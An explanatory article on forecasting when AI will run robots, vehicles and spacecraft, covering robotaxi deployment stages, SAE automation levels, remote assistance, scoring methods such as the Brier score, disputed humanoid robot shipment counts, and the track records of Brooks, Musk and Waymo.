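# Forecasting when AI will run robots, vehicles and spacecraft: methods and track record

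## What is being forecast, and the ideas needed to judge it

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) in the physical world mostly concern self-driving vehicles, robots that handle objects, and spacecraft that carry their own computing. Anyone who plans a bus network or invests in a rocket company needs some idea of when these machines will be in ordinary use, and in what numbers.

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire with no driver in it. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has let anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa hail one through its app since 14 October 2026, according to its *From the road* (2026). A humanoid robot has a torso, arms and usually legs, so that it can work in places made for people. At BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, robots from the company Figure have lifted sheet-metal parts into a fixture for welding. The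 start-up Starcloud launched a satellite in November 2025 carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip built for AI data centres on the ground. Starcloud hopes to build orbital data centres, which are satellites whose main job is to run computing for users on Earth. Onboard autonomy, by contrast, means that a spacecraft or rover makes decisions without waiting for commands from Earth. Forecasters who use evidence about one to predict the other should explain why it applies.

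### From demonstration to wide use

The robotaxi is a paid service, the factory robot worked in a pilot, and the satellite is a demonstration. In a demonstration, a machine does a task once or under arranged conditions. In a pilot, it works on a real street or in a real workplace, but for limited users or a limited time, usually with staff standing by. In a paid service, customers rely on it and pay to use it. Scale means that the machine is common enough, in enough places, to change how the work gets done. Deployment means that paying or operating users regularly use a machine for its intended work, which excludes tests and demonstrations.

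Waymo's expansion in 2026 shows how finely these stages can be divided. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) described plans to map a city's streets and run tests with specialist drivers at the wheel. *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reported in October that the company had begun tests there without a driver. Waymo was further along in Denver, where *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026) reported that selected users of the app could ride from September and that the company would add others on a rolling basis.

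In July, Waymo announced that it would soon drive in San Diego with nobody behind the wheel (Aere, 2026, *Driverless rideshare company Waymo to soon begin autonomous rides in San Diego*). In August it got the last approval it needed to start service (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*), and in October it opened the service to everyone. A forecast of "Waymo in San Diego by the end of August" would have been right if it meant approval, but wrong if it meant a service that anyone could use.

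Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next because the obstacles change. The maker of a demonstration can choose the conditions and try again until it works. A pilot project has to handle conditions its maker didn't choose, though staff can step in when the machine fails. A paid service needs permits, insurance and customers, and large-scale deployment needs factories, maintenance crews and a falling cost per machine. The roboticist Brooks (2026) similarly argues in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming they all move at the same one.

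A method that works at a small scale can also fail at a larger one. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. This had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks quotes Waymo's explanation that it had set up the confirmation checks during early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale.

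A technology can be likely to reach an early stage by a given date but unlikely to reach a later one. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a new kind of robot a 90% chance of a convincing demonstration by 2030. Given the demonstration, the chance of a pilot by then is 70%; given the pilot, the chance of a paid service is 60%; given the service, the chance of scale is 50%. The chance of scale by 2030 is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 19%. Whatever the numbers, the chance falls at each stage unless the next is certain to follow. Each later figure also has to allow for the time the earlier stages took, so a late demonstration lowers the chance of reaching every later stage by 2030.

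Evidence carries over better when one company repeats the same steps in similar places. If a company has gone from testing to open service in several American cities, its testing in another American city is a fair sign that open service will follow. That record is a less reliable guide to Germany, where the law and the roads differ.

### The levels of driving automation

Announcements about cars often cite a level of automation from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. It defines six levels according to whether the driver or the system steers and controls speed, watches the road and responds to it, and takes over when something fails (the "fallback"). The conditions in which a system can operate, such as area, road type, weather and time of day, are its "operational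 design domain".

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Any that a typical skilled driver could manage |

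At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, for example by combining lane centring with cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car in front. The human must supervise constantly and catch whatever the system misses, and is still the driver even when looking away. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". Product names can suggest otherwise. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", for example, requires constant human supervision, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey produced from a 2026 inquiry into driverless-car companies.

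The gap between Level 2 and Level 4 is larger than it looks from the numbering. A system that makes one dangerous mistake in several thousand miles can be a pleasant aid to an attentive driver but would be dangerous without one. Miles driven under supervision are therefore poor evidence that a system is ready to drive unsupervised, unless the company also publishes how often the human had to step in.

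Level 4 removes the human from both the driving and the fallback. If a computer module fails, the system switches to a spare or brings the car to a safe stop, which SAE International calls a "minimal risk condition". Everyone aboard is a passenger and may sleep. Robotaxis belong here. (At Level 3, by contrast, the person in the driver's seat can stop watching the road but must respond when the car issues a request to take over.)

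A Level 4 system drives itself only within a limited domain. Driverless shuttles on closed courses at airports have met the definition for decades, and SAE International notes that a Level 3 system in mixed traffic and bad weather is technically much more demanding. A claim of "Level 4" therefore means little without details of where, when and in what weather the system can drive. Level 5 has no such limits, except in conditions that would also stop a human driver, such as a white-out snowstorm. A forecast of Level 5 could therefore fail even if robotaxis operated throughout every large city. No Level 5 vehicle was on sale as of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

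Manufacturers assign the levels themselves, based on what they intend the system to do, so no test can establish a car's level. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits with a hand near the wheel. The level is therefore not evidence of how well a system performs or how far its development has progressed. SAE International also rejects fractional levels such as 2.5, and does not treat the levels as a ranking or as the order in which products will arrive.

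Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scheme. They found a mismatch between what it offers and what those groups understand and need, but concluded that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose. The everyday term "self-driving car" is worse because its meaning has changed. Brooks recalls that it once meant a car that a family could own and send anywhere, with no driver aboard or operating it remotely. Now people mostly use it for taxi services, so an old forecast about self-driving cars may concern a product that nobody currently sells.

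### Remote assistance and teleoperation

A vehicle with an empty driver's seat may still have help from a person elsewhere. In remote assistance, that person advises a machine that is stuck or cannot determine how to proceed, and the machine continues to do the driving. In SAE International's example, a car encounters unannounced roadworks, a remote worker supplies a path around them, and the car follows it by itself. In teleoperation, the remote person controls the machine's movements directly. SAE International calls this "remote driving", because writers use the word teleoperation inconsistently, and does not count it as automation. A system that relies, even occasionally, on a remote person to take over when it fails is classed as Level 3 rather than Level 4, whether or not anyone is in the car.

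Company practice does not fit the definitions neatly. In letters published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that its staff answer requests from the car with advice that the car's software can reject. Waymo said it had never used remote driving. It did have a tool that let staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but said it had used the tool only in training. Tesla wrote that its staff may take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla calls these staff "remote assistance operators", so a job title is not enough to tell which kind of help they give.

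Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote workers help their vehicles, and none would answer. Waymo argued that a raw count of requests would mislead, since the car resolves most of them before a person replies. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the share of sessions that changed the car's plan, which the senator also requested and Waymo withheld as a trade secret. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives figures that work out at about one remote worker on duty for every 43 cars in the fleet. That is far too few to steer the whole fleet, but the ratio doesn't show how much the workers' advice matters. It mattered a good deal in one case, in which federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker supplied wrong information.

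The rate of human help matters most for forecasts of scale, because every helper adds to the cost. Brooks expects it to determine whether robotaxis make money. For humanoid robots, human help is already a concern in demonstrations. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that all in-person demonstrations of humanoids handling objects relied on teleoperation. That is a sweeping claim from a longstanding critic of the industry's promises, but it is reasonable to suspect teleoperation in any video. A teleoperated robot that folds a shirt shows that its hands and motors are good enough, but the skill may be the operator's. Teleoperation is hardly an option in distant space, since a radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars and nobody can steer a rover there in real time.

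### Forecasts, targets and scenarios

A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, or a range in which a number is expected to fall. "There is a 30% chance that robotaxis will carry paying passengers in Germany by the end of 2028" is a forecast. A target is a date or number that an organisation says it is aiming for. Managers may choose a target to hurry their engineers or attract investors, and it can do either even if they privately expect to miss it. Readers therefore cannot tell from "We will build 10,000 robots next year" how many robots the speaker expects to build. If the company builds only 6,000, treating the target as a forecast made with 100% confidence could make the company seem worse at forecasting than it is, and readers who took it as the company's best guess could have expected too many robots.

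A scenario is a detailed story of how events might unfold. Its author may think it unlikely but write it so that people can prepare. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. "Cheap rockets lead to large orbital data centres by 2035" cannot be more likely than "there are large orbital data centres by 2035", since every future that fits the first statement also fits the second. Readers who mistake a vivid scenario for a forecast tend to think the more detailed version is more likely.

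### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

To turn a company's target into a forecast, a forecaster can start with how often such targets have been met. The past cases form a reference class, a set similar enough to the present case to learn from. The share of them in which the event happened is the base rate. If robot makers had announced 20 delivery dates and met 5, the base rate would be 25%. The forecaster would start from that figure, then consider what is special about the newest announcement.

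Choosing the reference class is the hard part. A Waymo launch in Germany belongs with Waymo's launches in American cities, with all companies' first launches in a new country, and with new transport services that needed approval from German authorities. Each class may give a different rate. A narrow class resembles the case more closely but holds fewer examples, so one more success or failure changes the rate a lot. Sensible forecasters try several classes and give a less confident number when the rates differ widely.

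Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of fifty events an 80% chance, about forty should occur. A single outcome is weak evidence of bad calibration, because events with an 80% chance fail to occur one time in five. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that forecasts are useful. If 30% of launches happen on time, a forecaster who gives every launch a 30% chance of being on time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which ones will be late.

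The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For an event that fails to happen:

- a forecast of 80% costs (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64
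- a forecast of 20% costs (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

Saying 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens, which makes a handy mark to beat. (Brier's original version adds up the gaps for both outcomes and so gives figures twice as large; anyone comparing published scores should check which version the authors used.)

Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to state their honest belief. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but announces p. The expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster expects the lowest penalty by announcing q. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, a forecaster who believed 60% would do best to announce 100%.

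Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Someone who knows nothing about robots can get a nearly perfect score by forecasting only that humanoid robots will not be in most homes next month. The comparison is fair when people forecast the same events at the same time, or when their forecasts are compared with the base rate. In the example where 30% of launches are on time, forecasting 30% for every launch scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. An expert who cannot get below 0.21 is forecasting no better than the base rate.

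## Writing a question that can be settled

Nobody can score the claim that "robots will be everywhere by 2030", because two people with the same facts could disagree about whether it had come true. Factories installed around 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024 (Kitson, 2026, *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*), so someone who counts factory arms could say that robots are everywhere already, while someone who takes "everywhere" to mean a humanoid in most kitchens could disagree for decades.

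To turn the claim into a question, the writer has to choose a unit, a threshold, a place and a date, name the source that will supply the number, and decide in advance how to handle doubtful cases. Forecasters call these rules the resolution criteria. For example, the question might be "Will the market research firm IDC report that more than 750,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2030?" This loses most of what "everywhere" suggested, but IDC publishes such figures, and informed people can disagree about the answer. In April, IDC forecast 510,000 in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). It now expects more than 750,000, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026).

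Even when a number comes from a research firm, the question writer needs to check what it counts. Smart Analytics Global's *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030* has a headline forecast of 810,000 robots, including four-legged ones. Four-legged robots made up 69% of the nearly 53,000 units the firm counted for 2025.

### Five counts of the same six months

The question "Will 50,000 humanoid robots ship in 2026?" could be hard to settle, even though a shipment is just a unit sent to a buyer, whatever the buyer then does with it. At least five organisations have counted shipments for the first half of 2026, and the highest total is more than twice the lowest.

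Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoid robots shipped worldwide, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 in *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), and IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Two Chinese industry bodies gave higher figures for China alone. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance claimed over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 counted over 40,000, or 97% of the world total, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

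The three research firms all include wheeled robots, so wheels, the most obvious difference in definition, don't explain the gap between them. IDC's category includes "semi-human" machines on legs or wheels (Tarre, 2026, *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*). Smart Analytics Global includes the wheeled G series from AgiBot, the largest maker (Humanoid.guide, *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs*), and so does Counterpoint. By contrast, under GlobalData's definition, which Verdict published, humanoids "typically" have two legs. DIGITIMES calls a wheeled machine with one or two arms "Humanoid Version 0.5". Whether to include wheels matters because CNMRA counted 20 new two-legged models and 17 new wheeled ones in the first quarter of 2026. Brooks expects the word to stretch further, to machines with three arms or with suction cups for hands, so the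 meaning of a ten-year question that says only "humanoid" will change.

The counts for individual makers give a better clue to why the totals differ. Counterpoint credits AgiBot with 9,700 robots and its rival Unitree with more than 7,000. Smart Analytics Global has 8,400 and 5,900, and IDC has about 8,600 and 5,000. That leaves roughly 5,000 robots from all other makers in the first two counts, but over 11,000 in IDC's. Part of the difference may be small, cheap, toy-like humanoids that families buy online for children's education or for company. IT之家 reported that IDC recorded the first shipments of these.

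A minimum height would also lower the totals. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, asks makers in its *Humanoid Robot Survey* to report robots up to 140 cm tall separately from taller ones. Unitree's best-selling G1 is about 130 cm tall, so a question that counted only robots taller than 140 cm would exclude most of what Unitree ships.

Leased robots and robots that stay with their maker are harder to count. AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese firms that rent out robots for shows, according to Counterpoint Research. If a rental firm buys an X2 and rents it out forty times, that is one shipment. If AgiBot leases out the robot itself, it might count once or not at all, and Counterpoint's announcement contains no rule for this. A carmaker that uses its own humanoids in its plant has shipped nothing to a buyer, although those robots may be doing more useful work than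 one that a university bought for a laboratory.

Even one company's records can contain several different robot counts. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded sales of 5,215, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. Some of the shipped robots were still waiting for customers to accept them at the end of the year. News reports often fail to distinguish these stages. AgiBot "achieved production of 15,000 humanoid robots" in June, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). This is almost certainly a running total, since no research firm puts AgiBot's shipments for the whole half-year at even 10,000, but it could be read as one month's output.

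"From China" is ambiguous as well. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reported that China "shipped" more than 19,000 robots. In IDC's table, that is the number Chinese customers bought, while Chinese makers supplied 95% of the world total, or more than 23,000. The answer to "Did China ship 20,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026?" is therefore yes if the question counts robots made in China and no if it counts robots sold there.

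### How the source changes the answer

The table shows how many robots would have to ship in the second half of 2026 for each count to reach 50,000.

| Count | First half of 2026 | Definition | Needed in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide | Legs or wheels, full-size or compact | 30,900 (1.6 times the first half) |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 worldwide | Includes wheeled and small models | Under 28,000 (1.3 times) |
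| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide | Legs or wheels; includes small home models | Just over 25,000 (about the same again) |
| Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers | Not given | Under 20,000 (two-thirds) |
| Committee of 100 | Over 40,000 from China | Not given | Under 10,000 (a quarter) |

The answer is almost certainly yes by the Committee's count. Counterpoint expects its count to pass 50,000 but doesn't say by how much, so a weak December could keep it from doing so. Smart Analytics Global has the lowest count for the first half but the higher of the two full-year forecasts, at nearly 60,000.

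The answer could easily be no if the IFR's count is used. The IFR counted only about 7,000 humanoid robots sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). For the same year, the research firm Omdia estimated 13,000 shipments, according to the Shanghai government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026), and IDC estimated nearly 18,000. Even if the IFR's figure grew by 432% over the whole of 2026, as IDC's did in the first half, it would reach only about 37,000.

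Morgan Stanley also forecasts 50,000 humanoid robot shipments for 2026, but for China alone, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). The bank started the year at 14,000, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and later to 50,000. This forecast does not support a worldwide figure of 50,000, which would include shipments in other countries.

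A version that can be settled might read:

> Will Counterpoint Research report that more than 50,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide between 1 January and 31 December 2026? The first full-year figure that Counterpoint publishes by 30 June 2027 decides the question, even if it is later revised. Wheeled, small and leased robots count if Counterpoint counts them. Four-legged robots do not count. "Over 50,000" means yes; "about 50,000" and "nearly 50,000" mean no. The question is void if Counterpoint publishes no figure by that date or announces that it has changed its definition.

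If Counterpoint publishes nothing, it is better to void the question than to settle it with IDC's count. IDC counts more robots, so switching to it would raise the chance of a yes even if the actual number of robots were the same. Voiding the question wastes some effort, but it doesn't reward forecasters for a lucky change of source.

This wording leaves the difficult decisions to Counterpoint. The writer could instead require two legs, a height of 140 cm and no leases, but then nobody would publish a count that met those conditions. The IFR's survey form comes closer to what many people want to know, because makers use it to report installations, defined as the start of productive work at the customer's site, and it has a box for robots that operate without remote control. However, makers that cannot supply installation figures may report shipments instead, so the total can mix the two.

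Estimates of what the robots are used for differ even more than estimates of how many there are. Counterpoint found that over 60% of shipments in the first half went to entertainment, research and producing training data, while manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, or about 4,000 robots between them. IDC put a similar group of uses to Counterpoint's first group at 69%. Smart Analytics Global reported that over 70% were for "industrial and commercial" use. A robot that a firm hires out to dance at shopping centres might count as entertainment in one scheme and commercial in another. A forecast that "most humanoids shipped in 2026 will go to workplaces" could be right or wrong depending on whose categories the question uses.

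### Whether a car with remote helpers is driverless

Robotaxis are easier to count than humanoids, but people disagree about whether they are driverless, because remote staff can advise the cars. Brooks argues that a car with such help is not what the industry promised. He says that "self-driving" implied Level 4 when he published his long-range predictions in 2018, but that all the American robotaxi services he has since examined relied on people the car could call when it met something it couldn't handle. After Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time, he wrote, "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS". He added that one had to assume the same of Waymo until it clearly stated otherwise.

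His argument is partly about money, and a robotaxi service has to pay people besides its remote helpers. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 to close a door that a passenger left open, which a taxi driver would do as part of the shift.

Waymo replies that the remote help is rare and is not driving, because the car's software can reject it. The SAE definitions support Waymo, since they allow remote advice at Level 4. Brooks's description of these services as less than Level 4 is therefore weak. His argument about what the public was led to expect is stronger, because those expectations were always broader than SAE's wording.

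Whether help is "rare" depends on whether it is measured by how often it comes or by how much of a car's time it takes. Brooks reports a common belief that the cars need it every few miles. Waymo has one remote worker on duty for every 43 cars, so if every car were on the road and every worker were always busy with a single car, the average car would be getting help 2.3% of the time. Suppose a car averages 15 miles per hour and gets 20 seconds of help every 4 miles. Four miles takes 16 minutes, so the car is getting help about 2% of the time. Help can therefore take up very little of a car's time and still come once in a typical city ride. Waymo has not disclosed its actual rate, and the staffing figure doesn't establish it because the workers may spend much of their shift waiting.

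A service can also depend heavily on help that it seldom uses, as San Francisco's power cut of December 2025 showed. For a forecaster, the practical problem is to choose a meaning of "driverless" that someone will be able to check. Three possible wordings are:

- *Nobody sits in the driver's seat.* Any passer-by can check this, but it lets in too much. Tesla's paid service in Austin in 2025 usually met it, with an employee in the front passenger seat ready to intervene.
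- *No employee is in the car, and nobody controls its steering, brakes or speed from elsewhere while it carries passengers.* Riders can check the first half. The second half depends on what companies tell regulators and legislators.
- *The car asks for remote help less than once per 1,000 miles.* This is closest to Brooks's meaning, but nobody can settle it until operators publish the rate.

The second wording is best for most purposes. A forecaster who shares Brooks's concern could add a separate question, such as "Will Waymo publish its number of remote requests per mile by 31 December 2027?" This question is easy to settle, and a yes would make the third wording usable.

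A question also needs to define "taxi service". At the start of 2026, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was giving free rides to people who had applied to join, while Tesla was charging vetted riders. A question that requires a paid service open to everyone would exclude both. Counts of cities also depend on how a city is defined. Brooks treats the San Francisco Bay Area as one of Waymo's five cities in 2025, although the service had spread south to San Jose, itself a large city. A question about "the 100 biggest US cities" should specify municipalities or metropolitan areas and name the list it will use.

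### No earlier than, by, and not in my lifetime

Brooks wrote his 2018 predictions in three standard forms. "NET 2032" (no earlier than) means the event will not happen before 2032. "BY 2031" means it will have happened by that year. "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means it will not happen before 2050, a fixed date that doesn't depend on how long Brooks lives. He has left the original wording unchanged and adds comments each January.

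A NET ("no earlier than") prediction is wrong if the event happens before the stated year, and it can't be confirmed until that year begins. "NET 2032" is correct if the event comes in 2032, in 2090 or never. A BY prediction can be confirmed as soon as the event happens, but it can't be proved wrong until the deadline passes, and the scorer has to decide whether "by 2031" includes December 2031. Brooks sometimes uses both forms together, as when he predicted that a major city would ban parking and human drivers from "a non-trivial portion" of its area NET 2027 and BY 2031. These are two forecasts, because a ban in 2026 would make the first wrong and the second right. The scorer would also have to decide how large "a non-trivial portion" is.

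The difference in timing can distort an interim score. If nine out of ten NET 2050 predictions will turn out to be right, the wrong one may have failed by 2035 while the other nine are still open. A table of settled predictions would then show one failure and no successes. Ten equally good BY predictions would show no failures until their deadline. A fairer interim check compares what every prediction, settled or open, implied for a given day with what had happened by then.

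It is also not obvious what counts as an error. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, and he now calls himself "way too optimistic". Read literally, his prediction is on track to be correct, since the share will not reach 30% before 2027. Brooks is treating 2027 as an estimate of when the share would reach 30%, which is a harder test than his wording requires. Either reading is defensible, but a scorer who applies one to Brooks and the other to his opponents can make either side look better.

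None of the three forms includes a probability, so anyone computing a Brier score has to choose one. Taken literally, Brooks's NET prediction gives the event a 0% chance of happening before the date. If it does happen by then, the penalty is (0 − 1)² = 1, the worst possible. If "no earlier than" really means a 10% chance, the penalty is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 when the event happens before the date and 0.1² = 0.01 when it doesn't. If one prediction in ten fails, the average penalty is 0.10 on the first reading and 0.09 on the second. If three in ten fail, the gap is larger, with averages of 0.30 and 0.25.

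Yes-or-no questions on forecasting sites such as Metaculus usually resemble Brooks's BY form, with two additions. Each forecaster gives a probability and can change it as news arrives, and the site prints the resolution criteria under the headline. If the criteria do not settle the outcome, the site can annul the question. The comments column in Brooks's table partly serves the same purpose as resolution criteria. For example, beside his prediction of a taxi service with dedicated stops, he noted that the stops would be marked and restricted like bus stops, not ordinary parking spots.

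The comments did not cover remote helpers, however. Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service with "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points would operate in one major city no earlier than 2032. He accepts that Waymo has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but objects that it has humans in the loop and that the car is more limited than a human driver in where it stops. He puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing". The prediction has failed under the second wording of "driverless" above, unless "arbitrary" means the rider's own front door, but it may still hold under the third. Since Brooks added the category years after making the predictions, and applies it himself, a sceptical reader will want to see his record scored both ways.

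His newer predictions, for the ten years to January 2036, are looser. One is that robots' "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands". He allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. But in criticizing current robots, he points out that people can grasp things they cannot see and handle several small objects at once in one hand, which suggests a test. A question could ask whether, by 1 January 2036, any robot on general sale will take five different coins out of a closed bag with one hand and put them one at a time into a slot. The robot would have to do this without remote control, in nine attempts out of ten, before independent witnesses.

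## Driverless vehicles: what was predicted and what is on the road

Official targets for driverless vehicles go back at least to October 2000, when the US Congress passed *Public Law 106–398*, a defence act. It set the armed forces a goal of having one-third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and one-third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. It also reserved $100 million for joint programmes between the services and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Army fell far short of the target, which its acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, called "pretty aggressive" in Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. She said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult.

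The act's definitions make the missed target hard to score. They covered only ground vehicles that the Army bought through the Future Combat System, a programme the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. Read literally, the target then no longer applied to any vehicles. Remotely steered vehicles would have counted, so the Army could have met the goal without any autonomy. Twenty years later FedScoop, a news site about government technology, described the goal as 30% of all Army vehicles, which would include supply trucks.

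The goal for aircraft was similarly narrow. It covered only unmanned planes that could penetrate an enemy's air defences, so the armed Predator drones that US forces were flying every day by 2010 didn't count. Someone who used the act as a forecast would have overestimated progress on unmanned tanks and might have overlooked the unmanned aircraft that did arrive.

### What executives promised

Brooks keeps a table of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives made around 2017. By his count in January 2026, the target dates for eighteen had passed, some by seven years, and none of those predictions had come true. He also marks the predictions he noticed had been retracted.

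In 2015 and 2016, executives confidently predicted that autonomous cars would arrive within about five years. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in December 2015 that "we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years". Six months later he called autonomous driving "a basically solved problem". Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a fully autonomous car in commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. Argo AI, which was developing the system for Ford, closed in 2022. Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer wrote in September 2016 that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, but human drivers still provided nearly all of them in 2021.

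None out of eighteen is a poor record, but it doesn't prove that such predictions never come true. If each had an independent 15% chance of coming true, all eighteen would still fail about one time in twenty (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05). The predictions also weren't independent. The executives were watching the same research and the same rivals, and one shared mistake about how hard driving is could have made all of their predictions wrong, so the table is weaker evidence than eighteen separate failures would be. Brooks also scores cars with remote helpers strictly, and a more lenient scorer might mark any predictions about taxis as late instead of unfulfilled.

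Amazon's promise of drone delivery was more cautious. Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in December 2013 that drones might be delivering parcels in four or five years. Amazon made a demonstration delivery in England in 2016 and began delivering to customers in two small American towns in December 2022, four or five years later than Bezos had suggested. But the start-up Zipline had been flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda since 2016, so a forecast that drones would be making regular deliveries somewhere by 2018 would have been right.

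### Tesla's dates

Musk made 24 dated statements about self-driving Teslas between September 2013 and July 2023. Twenty-two failed outright, and the other two were partly right. Tesla released a driver-assistance system for motorways in October 2015, a year after he promised one, and in November 2022 it gave its supervised "Full Self-Driving" software to every North American owner who had paid for it.

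Many of the failed predictions repeated the same claim. In every year from 2019 to 2023, Musk expected some version of full self-driving by that December. For most of a decade he put the goal one to three years away, so his dates were almost useless for predicting when it would arrive. He gave his most specific number in April 2019, when he said, "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". Tesla had none at the end of 2020. On 4 December 2026, the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 1,958.

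The record since 2025 is more mixed. In January 2025, Musk said that Tesla would launch an unsupervised paid service in Austin in June. The service opened on 22 June, but with an employee in the front passenger seat, and the first cars without one began carrying passengers in January 2026. Counting only cars without an employee on board, he was seven months late, a much smaller error than his earlier ones. He also said in January 2026 that production of the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, would start in April, and it did, though slowly.

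Musk's dates for expansion have been less accurate than his dates for single steps. Brooks records that Musk wanted Tesla's ride service in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025. None of these cities had driverless Tesla rides by then. Dallas and Houston got them in April 2026 and Miami in July. In October 2025 Musk also promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year. In November he cut this to doubling the existing fleet, which Brooks puts at 30 cars. The whole Texas fleet had only about 420 cars in September 2026.

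Two larger promises are due by the end of 2026. The first, made in April 2025, was for "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" in the second half of 2026. The second, made in January 2026, was for service in dozens of major cities. Both will almost certainly be missed, because the service is open in eight metropolitan areas and the Texas register lists fewer than 2,000 cars.

### Waymo's service in numbers

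The best public figures on Waymo come from California, where the Public Utilities Commission publishes data on operators' rides, miles and collisions. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026. That is about 51,000 a day, and 50% more than in September 2025.

Waymo's weekly rides reached a record in September after a poor summer, but the rate was only about 8% above the previous peak in April. The company had stopped using freeways for more than two months, resuming only at the end of July, and its third-quarter total of 4.08 million rides was 3% below the second quarter's. A forecaster would see rapid growth in the annual figure but almost none in the last two quarters.

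Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California during the quarter, and 47.9% of those miles had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Total miles rose by 18% while rides fell, so a forecast of growth would have looked much more accurate if it counted miles instead of rides. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for service in new areas, or that the partial return to freeways left cars badly spread out, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

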